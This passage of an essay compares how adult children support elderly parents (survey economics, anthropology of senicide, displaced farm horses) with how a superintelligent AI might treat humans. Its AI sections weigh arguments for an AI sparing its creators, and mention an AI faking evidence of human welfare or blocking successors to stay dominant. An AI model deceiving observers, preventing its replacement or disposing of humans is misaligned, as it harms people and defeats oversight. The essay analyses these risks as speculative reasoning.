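The French results conflict. *Private intergenerational contact in France and the demonstration effect* (Wolff, 2001) found that people with children visited their parents more. *Dynamique des transferts intergénérationnels et effet de démonstration* (Jellal and Wolff, 2005) examined several kinds of help in two French surveys and found little evidence for the theory. These studies make it plausible that some people support their parents partly to set an example, but they do not show that this motive alone would be strong enough to keep a parent fed.

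### An AI that expects to meet something stronger

An AI that had outgrown humans might still expect to be weaker than something else one day. Its developers might build a more capable successor, it might have rivals, or it might suspect that something stronger was already watching. If it thought its treatment of humans would affect how a stronger agent treated it, it would have a selfish reason to treat them well. Humans would then be like the first old people in Samuelson's economy, who receive grain without ever having given any.

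In 2023 three academics and a student published an open letter asking a future superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, to spare humanity even if it felt nothing for people. They gave many reasons. The AI might be in a simulation run to test it. It might meet aliens who would judge it by its record, or a hidden AI that did care about humans. It might also create agents that it could not fully control, because even light takes years to travel between stars, and sparing its own creators could help establish a practice of agents not destroying their makers. This last argument resembles Hammond's rule, with each AI as a generation.

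The "preserve progenitors" argument develops the point about aliens. It draws on a model by Hanson and others in which some civilisations spread quickly through space but are so rare and so young that their light has not yet reached Earth. If so, an AI from Earth might meet another civilisation's AI in a few hundred million years, and the other AI would want to know whether it could safely make agreements with it. An AI that had kept its creators alive and well could point to them as evidence of restraint, while one that had killed them could not undo it. Even an AI that was unsure whether aliens existed might think the possibility worth insuring against, since keeping its creators alive and well might take only a small share of its resources. Proponents present the argument as a possible temporary reprieve and do not expect it to replace the work of making AI care about people.

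### Three ways of reasoning about a stranger

Whether an AI would find this persuasive depends partly on its decision theory (its method of choosing between actions), because the 0.6 in the worked case would be different under different decision theories.

Suppose a man's mother has dementia, and his own son is away at sea and will never learn whether he visited her. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. The man's visits cannot influence a son who never hears of them, so under this theory they do not raise his chance of being supported later.

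Under evidential decision theory, he considers what his action would be evidence of. Sons often resemble their fathers. Suppose 80% of men who visit their mothers when nobody is watching have sons who will later visit them, compared with only 20% of men who stay at home. Visiting is then evidence that his own son will visit him in old age. The difference in probability is 0.6, so he counts a return of 12 and goes. A causal reasoner would object that his son's character is already fixed, and that he is making the journey just to give himself good news.

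Functional decision theory treats his choice as the result of a procedure that other people may also be following. If his son reasons exactly as he does, they will reach the same answer, so he should pick the answer he wants both to reach. If he thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his son reasons this way, and that otherwise their choices are unconnected, the return is again 12.

An AI that followed causal decision theory would spare humans for this reason only if a stronger agent was likely to find out and respond. One that followed evidential decision theory might take its own mercy as a sign that powerful AIs elsewhere were merciful too, but it might equally take its own ruthlessness as a sign that it was the kind of AI that survives. Functional decision theory gives the strongest reason for restraint, if the AI believes that many other powerful AIs reason as it does and it would prefer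 them all to spare the weak.

A stronger AI could follow the same decision procedure as a weaker one and still destroy it. An alien AI, for example, could spare the aliens who built it but destroy an AI from Earth, to which it owed nothing. An AI that already knew it was the strongest agent anywhere would gain nothing from a rule that protected the weak. It would keep such a rule only if it followed the policy it would have chosen before it knew how strong it was, as some decision theories recommend. Nobody knows which decision theory, if any, an advanced AI would follow.

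### How much the expectation would buy

A son can be nearly certain that he will grow old if he lives long enough, and he has watched it happen to his parents. An AI need not age, because it can move to new hardware and keep copies of itself. Developers now replace their models often, but that gives a model a reason to act only if it cares what happens to it afterwards. If its successor will share its goals, it has no need to win the successor's favour. If the successor will have different goals, the model may prefer to remain the last generation by stopping anyone from building a successor, much as the son in Cigno's account may prefer to save with a bank than rely on his family.

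A small chance of meeting something stronger could still matter, because the AI would have so much to lose. Suppose it owns resources worth 1,000,000 and thinks there is a 1% chance of meeting an agent that could take them all. As before, it counts a distant benefit at half its value and thinks treating humans well would raise its chance of good treatment by 0.6. The expected return from treating humans well is 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 3,000, so it would spend up to 0.3% of its resources on humans.

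If the AI had spread to thousands of stars, 0.3% of its resources could be far more than the Earth has ever provided. But if it had only the Earth, 0.3% would keep about 24 million people at today's average standard of living. In Mohseni's example, humans needed a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. The calculation also assumes that the stranger would approve of mercy. If the AI thought the stranger was just as likely to despise it for wasting resources on humans, the two possibilities would cancel out and it would spend nothing.

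A stranger from another star would also have to believe what it saw, and it would find it hard to tell whether humans were flourishing or had been drugged to look happy. An AI that could easily fake the evidence would not need to look after real people. Other AIs would realise this and stop trusting such evidence, so even an honest AI would gain nothing by producing it. An AI that really treated humans well could let inspectors in and keep records that were hard to forge, though the stranger might distrust those as well.

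Another difficulty is that the argument assumes the AI would give up little by sparing humans, and such a small sacrifice would prove little. A billionaire who gives a beggar a coin has not shown that anyone can trust him with a fortune. To convince a wary stranger, the AI might have to be far more generous to humans than it otherwise would be, and the more it had to give up, the less likely it would be to think this worthwhile.

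AIs may also have better ways to judge one another. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that one AI could inspect another's mind, or that two could jointly build a third that both trusted. How each had treated its creators would then matter much less. Defenders of the argument reply that an AI would be reluctant to open its mind to a stranger that might be more advanced, because it could expose its own weaknesses or be fooled by a convincing fake. This is a fair point about a first meeting between strangers, but it is weaker for AIs built on Earth, which might know a good deal about one another's design. An inspection that worked could also reveal that an AI had spared humans only for show.

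Finally, the stranger may not ask for much. Governments sometimes complain about one another's whaling, but they seldom let the welfare of whales decide whether they sign a treaty, and powerful AIs might give human welfare similarly little weight in their dealings. If humans seemed likely to build a rival AI or side with a newcomer, a stranger might even think it sensible to kill them. A stranger that did care whether an AI had kept its creators might be satisfied that they were not extinct. The AI could meet that standard by keeping a few thousand people in an enclosure, perhaps in misery, and leaving nothing for anyone else.

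## What adult children do when parents have little to give

Large surveys record what parents own, how healthy they are and what their children do for them, so researchers can test the four views on real families. But researchers can seldom compare the same parent before and after a loss of wealth or health. They mostly compare different parents, who differ in many other ways too.

### Parents with less to leave

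Bernheim and colleagues tested their theory of strategic bequests on American parents around retirement age who were interviewed several times between 1969 and 1975. They measured attention by how often the children visited or telephoned. They also separated wealth that would pass to the heirs (savings, property and life insurance) from Social Security and pensions, which would stop at death. If children visit rich parents because the parents can pay the fares, both kinds of wealth should attract them, but if they want an inheritance, only the kind they could inherit should.

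A simple comparison showed no clear link between children's attention to their parents and the parents' inheritable wealth. Bernheim and colleagues thought this comparison was misleading, because attention can also affect wealth. A father whose sons visit anyway may not keep money back to attract them. So they used each parent's lifetime earnings to predict how much the parent had to leave, and checked whether children gave more attention to parents with larger predicted amounts. This method assumes that earnings affect attention only through the inheritance.

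With this method, the link between inheritable wealth and contact from children became strong. In families with two or more children, holding another $3,000 per child in a form the children could inherit led to about one more visit or call a year. A parent who kept $3,000 out of an annuity gave up perhaps 2% a year in returns, so each extra contact cost about $60, though Bernheim and colleagues call this figure very imprecise. Pension wealth did not increase contact, and neither did inheritable wealth in families with an only child. The theory would predict the only-child result if an only child has no credible rival for the estate.

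They found that among parents in poor health, those with a lot to leave got much more attention from their children than those with little. Sick parents with nothing to leave got less attention than healthier parents with nothing to leave, although the sick parents presumably needed it more.

Bernheim and colleagues also report three attempts that failed. When they did not use earnings to predict parents' wealth, the fuller versions of their comparison suggested that children paid less attention to parents with more to leave. Following the same parents over time gave results that made no sense, and letters from children fitted the theory only weakly.

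The case therefore depends on lifetime earnings, which could affect attention in other ways. Parents who earned more could spend more on raising their children, who might now visit out of gratitude. Comparing inheritable wealth with pensions only partly answers this objection. A retired shopkeeper or farmer has more to leave and a smaller pension than a clerk who earned the same, and may see more of his children because they work in the business. Bernheim and colleagues reply that any rival explanation must also account for the different behaviour of only children.

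Perozek (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Strategic Bequest Motive*, repeated the test with more information about the children and their families and found that the effect of wealth was not robust. Angelini (2007), in *The strategic bequest motive*, describes the American and Japanese evidence as mixed and adds a European test covering 14,690 grown children of married couples in ten countries. The average child had about 160 contacts a year, counting every kind from visits to letters and treating daily contact as 312 a year.

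Angelini found that parents with more property had more contact with their children, about ten more contacts a year for each extra €100,000 of property per child. Financial wealth had no such association. Angelini's explanation, similar to that of Barczyk and colleagues, is that parents cannot easily sell a house without their children noticing. This explanation fits the American results less well, since they hardly changed when Bernheim and colleagues left housing out.

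Inheritance law also affected how often parents and children were in contact. Most of continental Europe reserves part of an estate for the children, so a parent there cannot threaten to disinherit them completely. Swedish parents with a living spouse could leave three quarters of their estates to whomever they chose, while Danish and Dutch parents could do so with half. Angelini estimates that the extra freedom led to about 12 more contacts a year with each child.

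These estimates have weaknesses. Without a correction for the effect of children's attention on parents' wealth, €100,000 of property was associated with only one extra contact every two years. Angelini made the correction by predicting wealth from the parents' education and the number of rooms in their house. But a house with more rooms is also easier to visit with small children, so the number of rooms could affect contact directly. The result for inheritance law comes from comparing a few countries, which differ in much besides their laws. The estimates also treat a phone call and a day of nursing as equal amounts of contact.

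If Angelini's larger estimate is right, a mother of two who gave away a €200,000 house would lose about ten contacts a year with each child. Most children would still be in touch every few days. Being a daughter rather than a son made nearly three times as much difference, and living over 500 kilometres away rather than nearby made about fifteen times as much. So the prospect of an inheritance may well lead children to give some extra attention, but these figures give no reason to think it accounts for most of the attention parents receive.

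### Parents in greater need

Lillard (1998), in *Helping Out and Paying Back*, summarises a study of Malaysian families in which children gave more help to widowed mothers and to parents in poor health, but rarely gave more when their parents' income fell. Lillard suggests that parents whose income fell could rely on savings, which earned high returns in Malaysia at the time. If so, the children were responding to need, as they would if they cared about their parents. But they may instead have been following a norm that required them to help a widowed or sick parent, but not one who had a bad year financially.

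Parents in need do not always get more support from their children. In *State care provision, societal opinion and children's care of older parents*, Haberkern and Szydlik compared 11 European countries. They note that partners and children provide most of the care for dependent old people, but some parents who need help get none from any child. In Angelini's data, parents in poor health had slightly more contact with their children, while depressed parents had slightly less. Depressed parents may be harder to visit, or they may be depressed because they get few visits.

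Pensions provide a sharper test, because they change parents' income without changing the parents themselves. In Becker's model, if the state taxes a son to pay his mother a pension, he cuts his gifts to her by the same amount, which economists call crowding out. Under the exchange motive, he may end up paying her more than before, because she has less need of the money he gives her for childminding and can hold out for more.

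*Do Public Program Benefits Crowd Out Private Transfers in Developing Countries?* (Nikolov and Bonci, 2020) finds that public benefits commonly displace private support. Jensen, and separately Maitra and Ray, estimated that state pensions for black South Africans displaced 20 to 40% of the private money going to old people. One estimate for unemployment insurance in the Philippines was much higher, at 91%. In the United States, an extra dollar of public welfare reduced private gifts by only 12 cents.

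The fall in gifts is evidence against pure exchange, since a son who paid only for services would have no reason to pay less when his mother's needs were met. But the fall is usually much smaller than Becker's model seems to require. One reason may be that most families give nothing in the first place. Suppose the state taxes ten sons 10 each and pays each of their mothers a pension of 10, and only two of the sons have been sending money, 20 each. If both behave as Becker predicts, each cuts his gift by 10. The mothers together gain 100 in pensions and lose 20 in gifts, so crowding out averages only 20 cents per dollar.

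For a mother about to lose her income, how much children respond on average matters more than why. If children give 12 cents less for each dollar a parent gains, and respond to losses in the same way, families would replace about 12 cents of each dollar lost. They might replace more if parents were destitute, since few American or European parents are poor enough to depend on their children for food. Nikolov and Bonci also argue that a long history of public transfers in rich countries has gradually weakened families' own arrangements for support. Children who have never had to support a parent may not be in the habit of doing so.

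### The same survey, opposite answers

Two teams tried to test the motives against each other and reached opposite conclusions, although both used the same survey of older Europeans as Angelini. In *Is It True Love?*, Alessie, Angelini and Pasini (2014) rejected pure altruism in favour of exchange. In *Caring for dependent parents*, Klimaviciute, Perelman and colleagues (2016) rejected exchange and concluded that children acted out of moderate concern for their parents in most of Europe and followed a family norm in some places.

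Klimaviciute and colleagues studied 28,780 adult children in 13 countries who lived apart from their parents and had at least one parent over 65. In the previous year, about 11% had helped a parent with tasks such as dressing, housework or paperwork, and 12% had received a gift of at least €250. About 30% of Czech children had helped, compared with 5% of Dutch children. Italians, Spaniards and Greeks who helped averaged over 33 hours a month.

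If adult children sell their help to their parents, the money parents give and the hours of help they get should rise or fall together as parents become richer. Suppose a mother pays her son his usual wage of 15 an hour for 10 hours of help, or 150 in total. If she becomes richer, she may buy 12 hours and pay him 180, or she may hire a professional for some of the work, buy only 6 hours from her son and pay him 90. Contrary to this prediction, richer parents in northern, central and southern Europe gave more money and got less help.

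If a norm fixed how much help children had to give, the amount would not depend on their parents' wealth. The results fit this explanation in Poland and the Czech Republic, the two eastern countries in the study, where neither the parents' wealth nor the child's education made a detectable difference. In the other regions, the results fit the explanation that children care about their parents, but less than about themselves, and help less when their parents can afford professionals because their parents then need them less.

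Klimaviciute and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because moderate altruism is compatible with many patterns of behaviour. They say the data do not rule out altruism, but it would be too strong to claim that it explains what the families did. *The Motives for Caring for Dependent Parents*, a summary of the work by the survey organisation SHARE, is less careful and calls altruism the main motive in most regions. The evidence for a norm is similarly weak, since it consists of effects that the researchers failed to find among about 4,000 children. With another statistical method, the norm no longer fitted eastern families as a whole, though it still fitted those with a single parent.

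Klimaviciute and colleagues disagree with the 2014 study by Alessie and colleagues partly because the two teams matched the data to their theories differently. Klimaviciute's team linked each child's help to the gifts that the same child received, and required one model to explain both. Alessie's team used separate samples for help and for gifts, and judged them separately. Both teams found that richer parents gave more money but generally got no more help, which Klimaviciute's team thinks contradicts exchange.

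The 2014 conclusion in favour of exchange came from the effect of the children's education, which the two teams interpreted differently. Alessie and colleagues treated education as a sign of a fixed income, while Klimaviciute and colleagues treated it as a sign of the child's wage, so that a better-educated child also loses more by taking time off. A surgeon may visit her father less than her brother the postman does, yet care about him just as much. If a model leaves out the wages she would lose, her fewer visits can look like a sign that she cares less.

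The two models also differ in who decides. In the 2014 model, the parent has all the bargaining power and controls both the gift and the help. In the later one, the parent chooses a gift and the child then chooses how much to help. A mother who controls both has no need to use a gift to encourage her son, but a mother who moves first may give more to encourage him, even if he cares about her. So the same pattern of gifts can be evidence of different motives, depending on the model.

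Neither study settles whether parents get help from their children in exchange for an inheritance. Klimaviciute and colleagues counted only gifts that parents made during their lives, so a mother who left her son the house in return for his help would be counted as having given him nothing. This helps explain why Angelini found that richer parents had more contact with their children, while Klimaviciute and colleagues found that they got less help. A daughter may phone her wealthy father every day but leave his cleaning to someone he pays.

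Among parents without a partner, whose results are the most useful for the widow's case, wealth made no detectable difference to how much children helped, in any region. Klimaviciute and colleagues suggest that helping a parent who lives alone becomes more of a necessity than a choice. If children responded only to need, a poor widow should get more help than a rich one, but she did not clearly get either more or less.

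### What the wills show

Two members of the 2014 team have since examined tax records for the whole Dutch population. In *Of Love and Other Motives*, Alessie, Angelini and Suari-Andreu (2026) studied 589,693 inheritances from 2007 to 2021 and found only weak evidence that parents leave money in exchange for help. In about 72% of cases, all the children received exactly the same amount. Daughters and children who live near their parents tend to help more, but they inherited hardly any more than their siblings. Gifts during the parents' lives went disproportionately to the children with less money, as we would expect if parents give because they care about their children.

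The team also compared sudden deaths with expected ones. Parents who know they are dying have time to reward the child who nurses them, so if parents pay for help in this way, they should divide their estates less equally when death is expected. The researchers found no significant difference.

These records contain no direct measure of help. Dutch law also guarantees each child half of an equal share, which limits what a parent can do with a will. And the mother may still have made a threat even if her will is equal. Under the rule that Bernheim and colleagues describe, a threat that works does not show in the will, because every child earns the promised share. But she would have to ask little enough of the son in Canada that he could earn a full share too.

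American parents divide their estates less equally. The Dutch study cites research by Francesconi and others, who found that more than a third of American parents with wills planned to leave their children unequal amounts, especially if they had stepchildren or a weak relationship with a child. Americans are freer than the Dutch to disinherit their children, so the American findings of Bernheim and colleagues may not apply well to countries where children can count on most of their share.

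### What parents gave long ago

If children help a parent to repay her early generosity, that generosity should still matter after she has nothing left to give. The Malaysian study found especially strong evidence of such repayment. Parents paid for their children's schooling, and the children with the most schooling later gave them the most money. But in a fast-growing economy, well-educated children could earn nearly three times as much as their parents had, so they could also afford to give more. Their gifts may reflect their incomes as much as any sense of debt.

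In Lillard, a married daughter who earned more gave more to her own parents but no more to her husband's. If she were following a general duty to support the old people in her family, she might have given more to both couples. She seems instead to have acted out of love for the people who raised her, or a sense of debt to them.

Ciani and Deiana (2016), in *No Free Lunch, Buddy*, study a case closer to that of the mother who gives away her house. They used Italian surveys from 1998, 2003 and 2009 to look at couples whose parents had helped them with housing when they married, for example by giving them a flat or paying a deposit. Years later, these couples were more likely than others to be helping the older generation. The link remained after Ciani and Deiana controlled for the couples' education and employment and for indicators of both generations' wealth. This finding is at odds with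 a simple theory of strategic bequests, which suggests that parents weaken their own position by giving early.

Families that get on well might both give more and help more, so Ciani and Deiana also used house prices to test whether the gift itself makes a difference. Parents gave less help with housing where and when homes were expensive, and couples who married in those conditions were less likely to help their parents later. This supports an effect of the gift, as long as house prices do not affect later help in some other way, which they might if, for instance, expensive regions also have more jobs for women or better public services.

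Couples who received a home often lived closer to their parents, which made visiting easier, but this explained only part of the link between receiving a home and helping. They may also have helped because they expected further gifts or wanted to set an example to their own children. A son who is given a flat at his wedding might infer that his parents have more to give. If so, he is still helping for future gain, and he might stop once he knows nothing is left.

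The Italian study counts a couple as helpers if either of them helps any of their parents or parents-in-law. This limits what it can show about repayment, because the people who got the help may not be the people who paid for the flat. French research that Ciani and Deiana cite found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between past gifts and present help.

Silverstein and others followed Californian families from the early 1970s and reported in 2002 that parents who had spent more time with their children, or given them more money, tended to receive more support in later life. Time together can produce affection as well as a sense of obligation, and the children may not know which of the two leads them to help.

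### Fathers who left

Studies of divorced families help to separate the effect of being someone's parent from the effect of having raised that person. In American research on disabled old people, the economists Liliana Pezzin, Robert Pollak and Barbara Schone found that divorced parents received fewer hours of help from their children than widowed parents did, and that stepchildren helped less than biological children. Pezzin and Schone had earlier found that fathers lost more support through divorce than mothers did.

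A divorced father may be just as ill as a widowed one, and he is less likely than a father who stayed married to have someone at home to help him. If need were all that mattered, his children would not do less for him. A rule that children must support their parents would usually cover him too, though many people would excuse a daughter whose father had walked out. The most natural explanation is that years spent together create affection or a sense of debt, and that children feel less of both toward a father who missed those years. This agrees with the Norwegian finding that a good relationship with a parent predicted help, while belief in a duty did not.

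Divorce does not happen to families at random. A man who drinks or is violent may lose both his marriage and his children's affection, and he might have lost their affection even if he had stayed married. Many children still help their divorced parents, including some whose parents gave them very little.

### What children say

Cox and Soldo analysed a 2000 American survey that asked people bluntly why they helped their parents. Many cited love, but some also said they felt under pressure to help or expected something in return.

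When adult children tell interviewers why they help their parents, their answers are probably more reliable if they are unflattering. A son who visits because he hopes to inherit the house has good reason to say he does it out of love, but he has little reason to claim the selfish motive if it isn't true. These surveys therefore probably understate how often people help for gain. They still give some evidence that different motives exist side by side in the same families, which studies of behaviour can easily miss when they test one model against another.

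### Dementia and an empty estate

The studies described here provide almost no direct evidence about the hardest case for any theory of support, a parent with severe dementia who has given everything away. They record whether parents are ill, disabled or depressed, but they do not separate parents who can still understand and respond from those who cannot. They also do not compare parents who have handed over all their property with similar parents who kept it. The Italian parents come closest to this case, but they gave years before they needed help, and many presumably still owned homes.

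A great many adult children look after parents with dementia, so support does not always stop when a parent can no longer reward it or complain. This does not show why these children help, or how many others have stopped. Klimaviciute and colleagues cite a study in which most people looking after someone with dementia found the experience positive and satisfying, but people who hated it may have given up before anyone could interview them. Klimaviciute and colleagues also cite research linking more than 20 hours a week of help with basic needs to depression and worse health, so continuing to help may seriously harm those who do it.

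Dementia weakens one selfish reason for helping a parent. Klimaviciute and colleagues note that a parent needs a fairly clear mind to use a will as a threat. Once a mother loses the legal capacity to change her will, she can no longer cut out a son who is already in it. If children visited mainly to stay in the will, their visits should fall at about that point. Researchers could test this by comparing families before and after the parent loses that capacity.

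Even that comparison would not rule out every hope of gain. Barczyk and colleagues point out that children who look after a parent at home can keep her out of a nursing home, whose fees might otherwise consume the estate. A son who nurses a mother who no longer knows him could therefore be trying to protect the house he will inherit. To rule this out, researchers would have to study parents with dementia who have no property left to protect. If their children helped them as much as other children helped theirs, gain could not be the reason. Care, a learned duty, a sense of debt and the wish to set an example would all remain possible explanations.

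### The four stages in the evidence

While a widow minds her son's children, we would expect him to support her whatever his motive, but there is also evidence that the childcare itself affects how much she gets. In Malaysia, parents who minded their grandchildren without formal pay received money more often, and in larger amounts, than those who did not. Exchange is part of family life at this stage, even if family members also love one another.

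While a parent owns a house, the predictions of exchange and care both hold in part. Property probably attracts some extra visits and calls, though how many is disputed. Practical help follows need more closely, and in most of Europe richer parents get less of it. The strongest version of exchange, in which children come only for the inheritance, does not fit Angelini's modest estimates or the equal division of most Dutch estates.

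In the European results, single parents with little wealth got about as much help as those with more. This counts against pure exchange, which predicts that once a mother gives her house away, her son will do no more than is needed to keep her from complaining. Becker's prediction that a caring son will make up her loss dollar for dollar also looks too hopeful, because crowding out is usually only partial. Sick, poor American parents got less attention than healthy ones, which suggests that some children do turn away. A mother who has given away her house can reasonably expect her children to go on helping, but not to replace what she gave up.

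Many children still support a parent who has reached the last stage of life and has dementia. Future gain can explain this only where the children have an inheritance to protect. Care, duty, a sense of debt and the wish to set an example all remain possible explanations, and we cannot yet tell from the surveys how much each contributes. Fathers who left their families get less help than parents who stayed, which suggests that much of this lasting support depends on the relationship the parent built earlier.

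## What happened to other dependants who stopped being useful

Unlike most of the parents in the family surveys, old people in small societies of hunters, herders and farmers had no pension or public nursing home to fall back on. They died if their relatives stopped feeding them, so their treatment is a harsher test of what keeps support going. Some horses, pets and even parts of cells also stopped being useful to a stronger partner they depended on.

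### Old people in 71 societies

In *Aging in Primitive Societies*, Simmons reviews a survey of 71 such societies that he published in 1945. Few people in them grew old, and those who did worked for as long as they could. Among the Chippewa of North America, old women made fishing nets, and an old man might watch the fire while his family slept. Inca law put people who were too frail for other work into the fields as scarecrows. Simmons concluded that the old were in most danger when the young could manage without them. He saw no evidence that people are born with an instinct to look after old parents. He thought they had to learn to do it, and that a society could lose the habit.

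Simmons rated each custom in each society as very important, somewhat important, present but unimportant, or absent. Baker and Jacobsen (2025), in *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly*, converted these ratings to scores from 3 to 0 and added them into indices. Their index of good treatment covers respect for the old and support from family and community. They checked which other features of a society were associated with good treatment.

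| Index | What it covers | Correlation with good treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Glorifying beliefs | Seeing the old as spirits, heroes or friends of children | 0.45 |
| Knowledge and advice | Giving expert advice, remembering social information, leading festivals | 0.43 |
| Direct work | Childcare, farming, trading, toolmaking, services for a fee | 0.38 |
| Titles | Serving as chiefs, elders or judges | 0.36 |
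| Social and ritual work | Conducting weddings and funerals, serving as priests or shamans | 0.21 |
| Market openness | Trade, money and private property in the society as a whole | 0.05 |

A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relation. The last two figures in the table could easily be due to chance. Baker and Jacobsen call the first index "inculcation" because they think parents deliberately taught their children to revere the old, but it measures the beliefs, not the teaching.

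These are moderate correlations from a small sample. Differences in old people's work account for only about 14% of the variation in how societies treated them. With 71 societies and a measured correlation of 0.38, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.56.

Gaps in the records are a bigger problem. In the 63 societies with a rating for respect towards old men, the average was 2.81 out of 3, so the recorded ratings hardly differ. Baker and Jacobsen counted missing ratings as zeros, so many of the differences between societies' totals come from what ethnographers left out. An ethnographer interested in old people would have noted more of their jobs and more of the respect they received. That alone could produce a correlation between the two. The ethnographer's interest would affect the market openness index less, since that index isn't about old people.

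Even perfect records could not show why people treated their elders well. A family might feed a grandmother because it wanted her advice, or ask for her advice because it already respected her. A village with plenty of food might be able to both feed her and find her light work. The indices also describe whole societies, so they can't show what happened to a grandmother once she had no more advice to give.

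### When old people became decrepit

Sokolovsky's *Status of Older People* reports that the anthropologist Anthony Glascock found some form of unsupportive treatment of old people in 84% of the societies in his worldwide sample, and killing of old people in about a fifth. Glascock, who did some of this research with Susan Feinman, distinguished old people who could still look after themselves from the decrepit, who struggled with the most basic tasks. Few societies treated all their old people alike. Many supported some and hastened the deaths of others, mostly the decrepit.

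Other counts of killing differ. Simmons found reports of customary violent death for the old in nearly a third of his 71 societies. UIA's online encyclopedia of world problems cites an unnamed study of about 95 societies, of which 13 killed the infirm old and 9 abandoned them. All these figures count societies that had the custom, so they don't show how many old people died this way. The share may have been small, since *Killing infants and the aged in nonindustrial societies* (Shalinsky and Glascock, 1988) describes such killings as occasional responses to short spells of hardship.

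The Chukchi of Siberia both honoured and killed their old people. Old Chukchi could own herds, and the Chukchi reserved reindeer milk for them because they believed it harmed the young. But TED's *What it's like to grow old in different parts of the world* reports that the Chukchi practised voluntary death, in which an old person asked to die. According to a 1916 account quoted by Simmons, the Inuit of Labrador treated old people with great respect and killed them when life became a burden, usually at their own wish.

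It is hard to know how freely old people asked to die. Güth, McMillan and Battegay (2025) argue in *Uncovering the “Hidden” Relationship Between Old Age Assisted Dying and … Senicide* that old people are killed because they are judged to no longer contribute, and that the old sometimes judge themselves this way. A woman who expects her family to leave her behind at the next move may ask for a quicker death without wanting to die.

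Simmons also reports that many old people urged their relatives to abandon them and explained how they had abandoned their own parents. Here the demonstration effect encouraged abandonment rather than support, since each generation learned from the last that a life should end this way.

Rules against murder did not protect the decrepit either. Shalinsky and Glascock found that people came to see them, through ritual, as no longer full members of society, so killing them did not count as murder. Anyone who relies on a rule for protection is at risk if the stronger party can decide whom the rule covers. An AI that had learned a duty to protect people might be dangerous in the same way if it also made the final decision about who counted as a person.

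### What protected the weakest

Whether people kept supporting their old relatives depended heavily on where they lived and how they got their food. According to TED, the geographer Jared Diamond observed that the killing of old people typically occurs among nomads or in harsh places with few resources. A band that had to keep moving could not easily take along someone who couldn't walk. People who left an old relative behind often left water, food, fuel and a lighted fire, which suggests that many of them cared but could not do more.

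Simmons found that abandonment tended to stop when conditions improved. This is encouraging for humans living alongside AI, because a very productive AI could feed them without risking its own survival. But he also found that the custom sometimes outlasted the hardship that had caused it, especially among people who feared the dead, so a habit of neglect that began during scarcity could continue after the scarcity ended.

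Ownership protected the old more directly. Simmons wrote in his 1945 survey that "property rights have been lifesavers for the aged". Old people owned livestock among the Navajo, the Yakut of Siberia and the Akamba of Kenya, and land in many farming societies. An old man in southern Africa told a visitor that he had chosen the site of his home so he could enjoy the sight of his cattle and corn. He didn't have to be strong enough to defend them, because custom and the authorities would enforce his claim. European farmers who exchanged their land for a pension similarly relied on courts to enforce the agreement.

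The correlation of only 0.05 between market openness and good treatment of the old does not necessarily contradict this, because the openness index measures whether a society had private property and trade, not how much of the property the old owned. The index also subtracts points for communal land, although sharing could help old people too. Among hunters who shared their catch, an old man might eat without owning anything.

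Old men also gained more from property than old women did, especially among herders. The Samburu of Kenya gave great authority to older men with large herds, but according to Sokolovsky, widows could not remarry and suffered materially and socially. Secure property rights can therefore fail to help many of a society's weakest members, because they own nothing.

Old people without property could sometimes get support because of what younger people believed. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari thought ostrich eggs too dangerous for the young, which left them for the elders. In some societies people thought that the very old were close to the ancestors and could ask them to curse a relative who behaved badly. Unlike most kinds of leverage, the threat of a curse grew stronger as death approached. It could also backfire, since people who feared an old woman's powers might accuse her of witchcraft.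 Such beliefs helped the old only as long as the young held them, so they would be of little use against an AI that could test whether they were true.

Baker and Jacobsen offer a model of why some societies put more effort than others into teaching reverence for the old. Parents can provide for old age by saving, or by teaching their children to value what the old have to give. A child who has learned this hands over a share η of the money he has left after saving and teaching his own children. If old people do no work, the share settles at

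η = β / ((1 + β)·δ) − k·(1 + β),

where β is the weight people put on their own old age compared with the present, δ is the cost of teaching relative to income, and k is capital's share of the economy's income divided by labour's. Suppose β is 1 and δ is 0.5, so that η = 1 − 2k. If capital earns a fifth of all income, k is 0.25 and children hand over half. If capital earns a third, k is 0.5 and η is 0. Parents then stop teaching, because they do better by saving.

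Everyone in the model can save. In a real society of this kind, an old man who had saved nothing would have no property to live on and no children brought up to revere him. The data hardly test the model. Glorifying beliefs were slightly less common in societies with more open markets, but the correlation was only −0.16, which could be due to chance.

The anthropologists Pamela Amoss and Stevan Harrell proposed a simpler rule, that the position of the old depends on what they contribute, how much of a burden they are, and how much they control what others need. Sokolovsky notes that nobody had tested the whole rule on a large sample of societies. The rule fits much of this evidence, but it leaves out care and cannot explain why anyone would carry a helpless parent who owned nothing. Some people did, and the surveys contain little about their reasons.

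Humans who depend on AI might be in a weaker position than these old people, who had usually raised their supporters and knew that those supporters would grow old too.

### Horses and mules

American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had taken over their work. Mohseni gives this as an example of what happens to a weaker partner when the stronger one stops needing it.

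Horses could plough a field as well in 1960 as they had before, but the ploughing was seldom worth the cost of feeding and stabling them. People would be in the same position if their work became worth less than the food and energy they needed.

Owners decided what to do with their horses one animal at a time. Many didn't breed replacements, and others sold their horses for slaughter, sometimes to makers of dog food. A farmer who was fond of an old mare could let her live out her life in a field, but his affection gave him no reason to breed another. Caring for living individuals does not necessarily keep a population going. An AI could likewise look after everyone now alive and take no interest in whether they had grandchildren.

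The number of horses later recovered to several million, mainly because Americans wanted to ride for pleasure. Owners may love their horses, but most of these horses also have something to offer, and people keep only as many as they want.

Humans start from a much stronger position than horses did, because they own the data centres and decide how to train AI, whereas horses had no control over farms or the design of tractors. People decided what happened to the horses, and tractors were only their tools. The comparison therefore fits best if AI remains a tool and the people who control it no longer need anyone else's work. Those people would be in the farmers' position, though they might find it harder to give up members of their own species.

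### A cell that lost its mitochondrion

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell best known for releasing energy from food, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Nearly all animals, plants and fungi still depend on them. Mohseni points out that the partnership is very unequal. Most of the mitochondria's genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over them.

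*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, has no mitochondrion. Guts contain little oxygen, so a mitochondrion cannot release much energy there. But it can still help build iron-sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins need to work. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes that gave them another way to build these clusters, and the mitochondrion then disappeared.

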